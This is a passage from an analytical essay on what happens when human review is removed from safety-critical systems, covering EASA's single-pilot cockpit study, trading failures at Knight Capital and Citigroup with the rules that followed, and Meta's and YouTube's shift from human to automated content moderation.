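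The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* set out how the agency planned to regulate these operations. The aircraft would need special certification, and the crew would have to be able to return to two pilots at any time. Pilots would also undergo mental health screening. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot alone in the cockpit deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people aboard.

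EASA commissioned the safety study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, so manufacturers and airlines did not judge the evidence themselves, whereas Waymo judges the evidence for its own cars. Manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations were all represented in the consultation group (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). The subject became so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and kept the project out of public events. That probably reduced pressure on the researchers, but it also meant less scrutiny from other scientists.

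*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared having two pilots on duty with having one flying and one asleep in some 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. It drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiments studied sleep, fatigue and boredom in an A320 simulator, and normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator. The lone shift lasted 150 minutes, including the time the second pilot needed to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

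The simulator results were mixed. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did in normal flight. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. The test therefore did not show what happens when a fire starts while one pilot is asleep.

The lone pilot's workload was comfortable in the A320 experiment but could become high in the A350 experiment when a complex system failed. Fatigue was a bigger problem, with 80% of the A320 crews reporting high fatigue during the lone shift. Several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off, and the pilots flying reported being bored throughout, as research on automation complacency would predict. In the A350 experiment, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake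 only after the other pilot returned.

### What the second pilot catches

A second pilot notices when the first falls ill. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite a rate of about 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common. Surveyed pilots recalled noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would be once in every 200 shifts flown alone. That figure includes extreme tiredness and relies on memory, and pilots who had seen a case may have been more likely to answer. Even if it is ten times too high, an airline with 20 such shifts a day would have a case every few months.

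Complete incapacitation of a pilot provides a rare direct estimate of a human backup's catch rate, meaning how often the backup prevents an accident. US records from the 1980s list 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. By the rule of three, the catch rate was at least about 94%. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. These figures may exaggerate the contrast because they come from accident data, which could miss a lone pilot who fell ill and recovered. Neither group included flights with one pilot at the controls and a second asleep in the back.

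The aircraft would have to detect the problem and wake that pilot. In a 1971 simulator study, colleagues took about 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. Rutten et al. found no instrument that could detect it as well as a person. A camera can detect closed eyes, but a co-pilot can also notice sweating or odd decisions and ask a question. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but a problem starting at a random moment would then go undetected for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

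The sleeping pilot is also of limited use at first, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. A procedure could keep the pilot away from the controls until it passes, but most participants in the A350 experiment found such a procedure hard to follow when something was going wrong. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves a person only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeper would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask.

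The hardest job to replace may be *cross-checking*, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions and actions. Software can do this for predictable tasks, such as whether the crew has entered a sensible altitude. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could do it for everything, so a lone pilot would have to check their own work. They also identified a more basic problem with toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks, but the shift lasts two and a half. A lone pilot who can't wait would have to rely on the only other pilot, who may be half asleep.

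Supporters of the idea can point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Lone shifts would be longer, and airlines would plan flights around them, but the risk is not entirely new. Lone shifts might also leave pilots better rested for the landing, though the study could not determine whether they would.

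### What "equivalent" requires

Both the study and EASA's rulemaking used the standard of an *equivalent level of safety*, meaning that a new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. In June 2025 Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalence with today's two-pilot cockpit "can currently not be demonstrated". They reached this conclusion because evidence was missing. They did not estimate how much more dangerous one pilot would be, and the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to make up for the second pilot's absence.

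The study's test was arguably too strict. EASA asked for an equivalent overall level of safety, but the researchers often looked for a replacement that matched the co-pilot at each separate job. A new cockpit might detect illness more slowly and still be safer overall if it avoided enough other accidents. Showing this would require numbers for both effects, and there are hardly any for the routine errors the second pilot catches. Regulators could count engine shutdowns and measure touchdown points, but when one pilot says "check your altitude" and the other corrects it, there is usually no incident to report.

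EASA has left a way to reopen the question. Manufacturers would first have to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and health, and deals with security threats, then prove its benefits in normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible, and it could produce the missing numbers if airlines recorded which errors the cockpit caught, which ones the second pilot caught, and which the cockpit would have missed. Without those records, years of safe two-pilot flying would not show how much the safety depended on the second pilot, just as supervised robotaxi miles do not show how much it depended on the supervisor.

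Manufacturers argue that modern automation, with new procedures and training, can support a lone pilot in cruise, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. The pilots' unions reject the idea altogether. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, calls it "a dangerous idea", according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement in which the International Transport Workers' Federation announced that it had joined the pilots' campaign. The unions have jobs at stake, as they did in 1981, but the independent evidence supports them more than it did then. In 1981 airlines had years of experience with the smaller crew, but no large airliner has a comparable record with one pilot.

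EASA has not changed its position in 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit. This fits its plan to develop the technology before reconsidering the two-pilot requirement.

A dispute over small American jets shows that the number of pilots required can depend heavily on who has to prove whether one is as safe as two. Regulators accept one pilot in some small aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people. Several older models of the Cessna Citation require two, but in 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions to fly them with one. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency reasoned that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. EASA had a similar lack of data in 2025 but kept the second pilot.

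The FAA had strong reasons for ending the Citation exemptions in September 2026. A review had found falsified records and improper training, and 13 of the 14 holders in one group of training providers had lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. The providers had no continuing contact with the pilots they approved, so nobody was well placed to check that the conditions still held.

The accident figures are weaker evidence. According to the notice, these Citations, flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other small Cessna jets flown by one pilot. Since both groups had a single pilot, the comparison cannot show how much a second pilot improves safety. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, instead described it as a comparison with two-pilot flights. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot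 Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that trade groups have asked the agency to release its data. They also want it to consider allowing single-pilot flights again with extra training and approved aircraft modifications.

In 1984 the FAA expected the exemptions to provide data on flying with one pilot. Forty years later, it was still calculating the accident rate per aircraft, without adjusting for hours flown.

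## What replaced human review when trading was automated?

US exchanges and brokers removed human review from share trading before most of the rules that now replace it existed. Regulators wrote those rules after expensive accidents. Aviation regulators, by contrast, asked for evidence before they let pilots do fewer checks.

### How orders lost their reviewers

In the 1990s, an investor who wanted to sell a large block of shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) usually phoned a broker. The broker's trading desk passed the order to a floor broker, who took it to the post where a *specialist* ran trading in that stock. The specialist matched buyers with sellers and had a duty to keep prices orderly, if necessary by trading with the specialist firm's own money. The broker's risk staff reviewed the resulting positions later. Any of these people could ask whether the client had really meant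 to sell ten million shares, although catching typing errors was only a small part of their work.

Exchanges and brokers replaced people with computers because computers were faster and cheaper. Federal rules adopted in 2005 let other markets ignore a quoted price unless a computer could trade against it immediately, so an exchange that relied on specialists would lose business. NYSE responded with a "hybrid market", which it planned to introduce in five phases (Federal Register, 2006). The second phase gave specialists their own algorithms, and the third lifted restrictions on automatic trading. The wait for a typical order fell from about ten seconds to less than one.

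NYSE automated trading in steps, with a limited pilot. But the public comments were mostly about liquidity, order routing and the specialists' trading privileges, and nobody seems to have estimated how many bad orders the people on the trading floor had been stopping. By 2010 some brokers had gone further and were letting fast-trading clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any check by the broker.

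### The slow mode of 6 May 2010

In NYSE's hybrid market, a stock hit a "liquidity replenishment point" when its price moved too far too quickly. NYSE then briefly stopped automatic trading in that stock, which gave people and other firms' computers time to send in new orders.

The mode's hardest test came on 6 May 2010. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, describes how prices, already down on news of Europe's debt crisis, fell by more than another 5% within minutes after 2:30 p.m. and recovered almost as fast. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but a few traded at one cent. Those prices were "stub quotes", placeholder bids that market makers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept. Software instructed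 to sell at the best available price sold at one cent, a price that a person selling for a client would have questioned.

Traders disagreed about whether NYSE's slow mode had helped. The same stocks traded on other exchanges, which did not slow down. Some argued that sell orders moved to those exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, and pushed prices lower. Others thought the pause had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. In the futures market, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price then rebounded. That contract traded on only one exchange, so the pause, unlike NYSE's, covered the whole market for it. This one case doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound.

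The two agencies' final report, published that September, traced some of the selling to one investment firm. The firm had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and the algorithm finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Two sales on different days are a weak comparison, but a person trading manually could have stopped selling when the price collapsed.

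Regulators then introduced trading pauses that apply on every exchange. Since 2013, "limit up-limit down" rules have blocked trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price. If a stock stays at the edge of its band, trading in it stops for five minutes. NYSE objected but had to retire its own slow mode, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

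A market-wide pause can limit how far prices move, but it may not save a firm whose own software is trading by mistake. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The code counted the shares it had traded, so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete.
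2. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed software for a new NYSE programme. The new software reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven servers and missed the eighth, and no second person checked.
4. When the programme opened on 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders.

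Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Many people at Knight could have noticed the fault. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position growing in one account, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

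The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted in less than a second. A stop at $100 million would have acted within a minute and, if losses were proportional to the size of the positions, would have reduced Knight's loss to roughly $7 million.

Knight had installed the software on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the NYSE programme did not start until 1 August, so the new code presumably handled no live orders in the early stages. Installing it in stages was of little use because the software did not have to pass a test at each stage.

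The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed only that problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

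### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight's staff never saw the mistaken orders before they went to the market. A trader at Citigroup in London did see a mistaken order, on 2 May 2022, and approved it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices markets, and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, later fined the bank a total of about £62 million.

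The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. That created a $444 billion basket of orders for 349 stocks. The trader checked one field to confirm the size. The field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a data feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale.

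A pop-up then listed 711 warnings and showed the first 18. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 of them to *hard limits*, automatic blocks that a trader cannot click past. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader could override together with one click, and did so without scrolling down. The only warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because of the missing data. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

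| Safeguard | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits at order entry | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Warnings and final confirmation | $0 | $196 billion |
| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| Trader cancels the rest | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion sold |

The automatic controls stopped about 93% of the total, not counting the orders rejected partly because it was a bank holiday. The sales that went through still coincided with a brief fall of about 4% in a European share index, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

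The trader ended the incident eleven minutes after approving the basket, having opened a different screen, seen an impossible risk figure and worked out what had happened. The trader had time to do this because the trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day. If it had traded at Knight's pace, the bank would have lost far more money in those eleven minutes.

The human monitors did worse. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. While the market was falling, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

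### Warnings and hard limits

A warning leaves the decision with a person, so it has the same weakness as any human backup. Suppose a desk sees 1,000 warnings on correct orders for every warning on a mistaken one. A trader who overrides them all without reading is right 99.9% of the time, and works faster than a colleague who reads them. The Citigroup trader was also asked to check their own mistake, after already seeing the number they expected.

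Hard limits don't depend on a person staying alert, and a firm can measure how many errors they catch by sending test orders through the system. But they have to cover the right orders and be set low enough. From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which stood at $4 billion in 2022. That limit would have stopped the whole order, but the bank had never extended it to London. London did have a limit of $2 billion on each stock, but it was too high to be much use. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million, and Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days afterward.

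A hard limit must also be higher than a desk's largest legitimate order. The $4 billion limit would let through a mistaken $3 billion basket, about fifty times what the trader intended. Warnings are still useful for orders that are unusual but possibly correct. A better warning would show only the order's total value and go to a second person for approval.

Firms can also weaken a limit without removing it. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved 5%. In March 2020 the bank raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, then did not review it for more than two years. It restored the 5% threshold four days after the mistaken order. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders had changed a maximum-size control in another Citigroup system 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

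### What the rules require now

Regulators now require or operate several automatic checks where people once looked at orders.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Reject orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicates, or that would break a credit or capital limit | Mistakes that stay below the limits |
| Caps on a new algorithm | Limit its orders, positions, instruments and trading venues from the first day | Faults that appear only at larger scale |
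| Kill switch | Cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once | Trades already made while staff decide whether to use it |
| Circuit breakers | Pause a stock or the whole market after a large price move | Errors that barely move prices |

In the US, Rule 15c3-5 makes the broker responsible for pre-trade limits and requires its chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. The European rule, Regulation 2017/589, says more about how a firm introduces an algorithm. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, get approval from someone designated by senior management, and set caps on its trading before it starts. These caps serve the same purpose as Waymo's mileage limits on new software. The regulation also restores human review where it is most useful, for the few orders that a firm still wants to send after its limits have blocked them. Risk staff must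 verify each of these orders, and a designated person must authorise it.

But each firm chooses its own figures, and some choose better than others. The European rule had been in force for more than four years when Citigroup's trader pressed "OK". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how firms that trade with their own money follow the UK version of the rule. It covered ten firms, according to Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that governance and self-assessment had improved since a similar review in 2018, but that the FCA also found outdated policies, poor documentation and uneven oversight by compliance staff. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows that the regulator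 required two firms to attest formally to their progress. Poor documentation makes controls harder to review. Knight's reviewers spent much of their time correcting an incomplete list of controls before they could evaluate any of them.

### The closed floor

NYSE still had people on its trading floor in 2020. It closed the floor on 23 March after several employees tested positive for COVID-19, and reopened it on 26 May with fewer traders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). All trading was electronic in between. The closure was unrelated to how well the floor was working, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment on the effects of removing people from the floor.

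*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses a "difference-in-differences" design to separate the effect of the floor's closure from that of the pandemic. It measures how trading changed for stocks that lost the floor, then subtracts the change for control stocks that did not. If pricing errors had risen by 24% in the first group and 20% in the second, for example, the paper would attribute four percentage points to the closure. The method assumes that trading in both groups would have changed by the same amount if the floor had stayed open.

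Closing the trading floor made trading worse. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, and prices strayed further from their estimated true values. These pricing errors grew by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. Roesch argues that people on the floor pass on information in ways electronic trading cannot, and that clients can give a broker some discretion over how to trade.

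The result is less certain because the Federal Reserve announced unlimited bond purchases and new support for company borrowing on the day the floor closed, which may have affected NYSE-listed companies differently from the controls. Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings, which helps, because similar coincidences would have had to occur then to explain those results too.

The study shows that people were still improving prices, but it is weak evidence of how many dangerous errors they caught. The floor was closed for 44 trading days. Even if no disaster happened in that time, the rule of three would only put the daily chance of one below about 7%, with 95% confidence. Market makers also kept working from elsewhere, so the closure mainly removed a meeting place rather than human judgement.

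NYSE reopened the floor partly because it sells floor access as a service. It published its own study claiming that floor traders save investors millions of dollars a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020). Ed Tilly, who ran the rival exchange company Cboe, said in the same report that customers decide when a floor closes, by no longer finding it useful. Customers can judge the prices they get every day but are poorly placed to judge protection against a failure that happens once in ten years.

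### AI agents that place trades

The trading rules apply to AI agents because of what the agents do, whatever technology they use. The FCA's notice on Citigroup defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. A language model that picks shares and sends orders for an investment firm fits that definition. The US market access rule also covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection, so an agent using a customer's account faces the same limits as the customer. Neither rule requires a person to approve each order.

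FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, listed AI agents that act without human approval as a risk in its 2026 oversight report. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to record and restrict what agents do. The suggestions do not include a test that an agent must pass before it trades without human approval. Brokers that accept orders from customers' software generally hold the customer responsible for any order the software sends.

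The existing limits would stop an agent from repeating Citigroup's mistake, but they mainly protect the broker and the market. If a false news story led an agent to sell someone's retirement savings in twenty ordinary-sized orders, every order could pass those limits. The customer would need tighter ones, such as a cap on each day's trades or a separate account holding little money. Asking the customer to approve every order would help only as long as the customer read the requests, and the same problem arises with approval requests from coding agents.

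AI agents are also harder to test. Under the European rule, a firm should retest an algorithm after a substantial change, but an agent's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model or when the agent reads something new, and the firm may not notice either event. Many customers may also use the same model, and their agents could all sell at the same time. Each broker would see only its own customers' orders, all within their limits, so the market-wide circuit breakers might be the first safeguard to respond.

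## What did social media platforms know when they cut human review?

In March 2020, social media companies sent home many of the people who decided which posts to remove. The next few months were an unplanned test of moderation with far fewer reviewers, and the companies published some of the results. So when Meta and TikTok chose to cut human review in 2025 and 2026, the industry already had data on operating without much of this safeguard. Uber had no such data when it cut its test crews. The companies have published much less about the AI that is now replacing reviewers.

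### How a post comes down

A *classifier*, a model trained on earlier decisions, scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform sets two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the higher one and sends those between the two to a person. The rest stay up unless someone reports them. Authors can appeal a removal, and a person usually reviews the appeal.

Suppose that 4,000 of a million posts are harmful, and the classifier scores them like this:

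| Score | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 980 | 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 870 | 130 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Below 0.50 | 550 | 994,950 |

The next table assumes, generously, that human reviewers are always right, and ignores reports and appeals.

| Arrangement | Harmless posts removed | Harmful posts left up | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
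| Software removes above 0.95, people check 0.50 to 0.95 | 20 | 550 | 99% |
| No people, software removes above 0.95 | 20 | 3,020 | 98% |
| No people, software removes above 0.80 | 150 | 2,150 | 92.5% |
| No people, software removes above 0.50 | 1,050 | 550 | 77% |

Among the posts the classifier was unsure about, the reviewers were removing 2,470 harmful ones and leaving up 1,030 harmless ones. Without the reviewers or a better classifier, the platform can only move the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

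The last column, called *precision*, is a poor guide to missed harm, which depends on the *false-negative rate*, the share of harmful posts the system lets through. At a threshold of 0.80, precision is 92.5%, but the false-negative rate is 54%.

### YouTube removes too much

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who each quarter clear millions that broke no rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how, with fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what they had time to check, leaving more harmful videos up, or let the software remove more by itself, losing some harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

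The table combines counts from Tubefilter (2020), MyJoyOnline and The Verge Today with YouTube's own percentages.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but they won twice as often in the second. This is good evidence that YouTube was making more mistakes, but it doesn't show how many removals were wrong. About 160,000 certainly were, give or take some appeals carried over from the previous quarter. If creators who broke no rules were at least as likely to appeal as those who did, at most half of all removals, or 5.7 million, were wrong. The true number could be anywhere in that 35-fold range. Checking a random sample of removed videos,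 whether or not anyone had appealed, would have narrowed the range a great deal.

YouTube limited the damage by putting extra staff on appeals. It also did not issue a strike (a formal penalty against a channel) for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of a violation. In September 2020 it started bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter. YouTube could see its error rate rising in routine statistics, whereas Waymo and Uber put people back in their cars after incidents on the road. Bringing reviewers back was also easier because they were becoming available again.

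### Facebook removes too little

Facebook (now Meta) published figures that are more informative about missed harm. The table draws on Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, as well as the company's data and its next quarterly report. Facebook later revised some of its 2020 counts.

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
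| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Action on hate speech more than doubled because the company had extended its detection software, including in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. But action on suicide and self-injury fell by 79% on Instagram and by nearly half on Facebook. Rosen, who ran the company's work on harmful content, attributed these falls to having fewer reviewers, since the company relied heavily on people to handle this kind of content.

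By the third quarter, with review capacity still reduced, the Instagram count was back at 1.3 million (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). If users posted about as much of this material throughout, the missing reviewers had been responsible for roughly four-fifths of the action against it. Estimates of how much a human backup contributes are rare, and this one leaves out posts that neither people nor software found.

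The counts are also a rough measure of the harm missed. Facebook's count for the same kind of content had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million between late 2019 and early 2020, even though reviewers were at work for most of that time, so something other than the loss of reviewers can change the counts a lot. The remaining reviewers also concentrated on the most harmful posts, so the harm missed may have been smaller than the counts suggest.

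Appeals against Facebook's removals also mostly stopped. The digital rights group EFF found no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter and very few on Facebook. In the first quarter, Instagram users had successfully appealed the removal of 16,200 posts as child nudity or exploitation. In the second, the company restored 10 such posts. It removed about half as many that quarter, so at the first-quarter rate it would have restored nearly 8,000. Facebook could still find some mistakes without appeals, and it restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020).

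The best measure of missed harm is *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Facebook estimates it by labelling a sample of what people see, so it does not depend on reports or appeals. Facebook stopped estimating prevalence for nudity and graphic violence that quarter because it had prioritized removing harmful content. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only a ceiling of 0.05% of views, so it would not have shown a rise from 0.01% to 0.04%. Losing the reviewers therefore also left the company much less able to measure the effects of their absence.

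### Meta raises the threshold

Meta's first big change in 2025 was to scale back automated moderation. On 7 January, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company's filters would focus on illegal and severe violations and require "much higher confidence" before removing anything, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. For less serious violations, Meta would act only after someone reported a post. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said automated scanning had caused too many mistakes.

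By the middle of 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Raising the threshold for removing posts should reduce mistakes, but it should also leave more harmful posts up. In the third quarter, the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and bullying rose on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affected how staff labelled the samples. That may well be right, but Meta changed how it measured harm in the same year that it changed how it removed harmful posts, so outsiders can't separate the two effects. Labelling one sample under both the old and new procedures would have shown how much of the rise came from the change in labelling.

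Meta was also using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to remove posts from the human review queue when the company was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This saves reviewers' time, but mistakes are hard to notice because the person who wrote a harmful post that stays up has no reason to appeal.

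### Automating the risk review

In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its internal *privacy and integrity reviews*. According to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), these reviews assess whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and people did almost all of them until recently. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex questions.

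That division makes sense if the system can tell which changes are low-risk. A mistake is most dangerous when a change looks routine, because no person then examines it. These decisions are also harder to evaluate than decisions about individual posts, because Meta makes far fewer of them, the harm may take months to appear, and nobody can file an appeal when the review overlooks a risk. Meta could send a random sample of automated approvals to experienced reviewers who haven't seen the system's answer and count how many they would have stopped.

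### Meta's case for replacing reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and hands over enforcement only when the AI has consistently beaten the existing system in every test. People still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

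Meta published three main results:

- In a test on adult sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- User reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by 80%.

The solicitation result is the strongest evidence because it covers both kinds of error, but Meta gave no sample sizes or false-negative rates and chose which results to publish. The 5,000 scam attempts are a good reason to add the AI, but the case for removing people depends on what they catch that the AI misses, which that figure doesn't show.

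Suppose the AI finds 600 of 1,000 violating posts and reviewers find 300, half of which the AI missed. Removing the reviewers would raise the number of missed posts from 250 to 400, even though the AI finds twice as many as they do. Meta's condition accounts for this if "existing system" means people and software together, but comparing the AI with people alone does not.

In December 2025, Meta expected the transition to take "the next few years". But by June 2026, LLMs had taken over half of all human review requests, and Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), presents this as a share of staff instead of requests.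 The two measures differ because the cases left for people are likely to be slow and difficult.

The Financial Times' sources said Meta cut human review mainly to help pay for its enormous investment in AI, and that the cut would save billions of dollars. Meta denied that this was the motive. Whatever its motive, Meta sets the test, judges the result and keeps the savings, much as robotaxi companies do when they remove a driver.

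The early results on wrongful removals are fairly encouraging. Precision rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026 on Instagram, and from just over 90% to around 91% on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.10% to 0.07%, which Meta credits to LLMs. The prevalence of graphic violence rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Both explanations are plausible, but both also favor Meta's decision to rely on AI.

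These figures have become harder to interpret because Meta now also uses AI to help measure prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced the change. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, a post whose coded phrase both misread will stay up and count as harmless. Measured prevalence would then stay steady while harm increased. Meta can guard against this by having people label part of every sample, so some human reviewers are worth keeping even if they never remove a post.

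A fault in automated enforcement can also affect a whole platform at once, just as a software fault can affect every car in a fleet. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period.

### TikTok and the missing risk assessment

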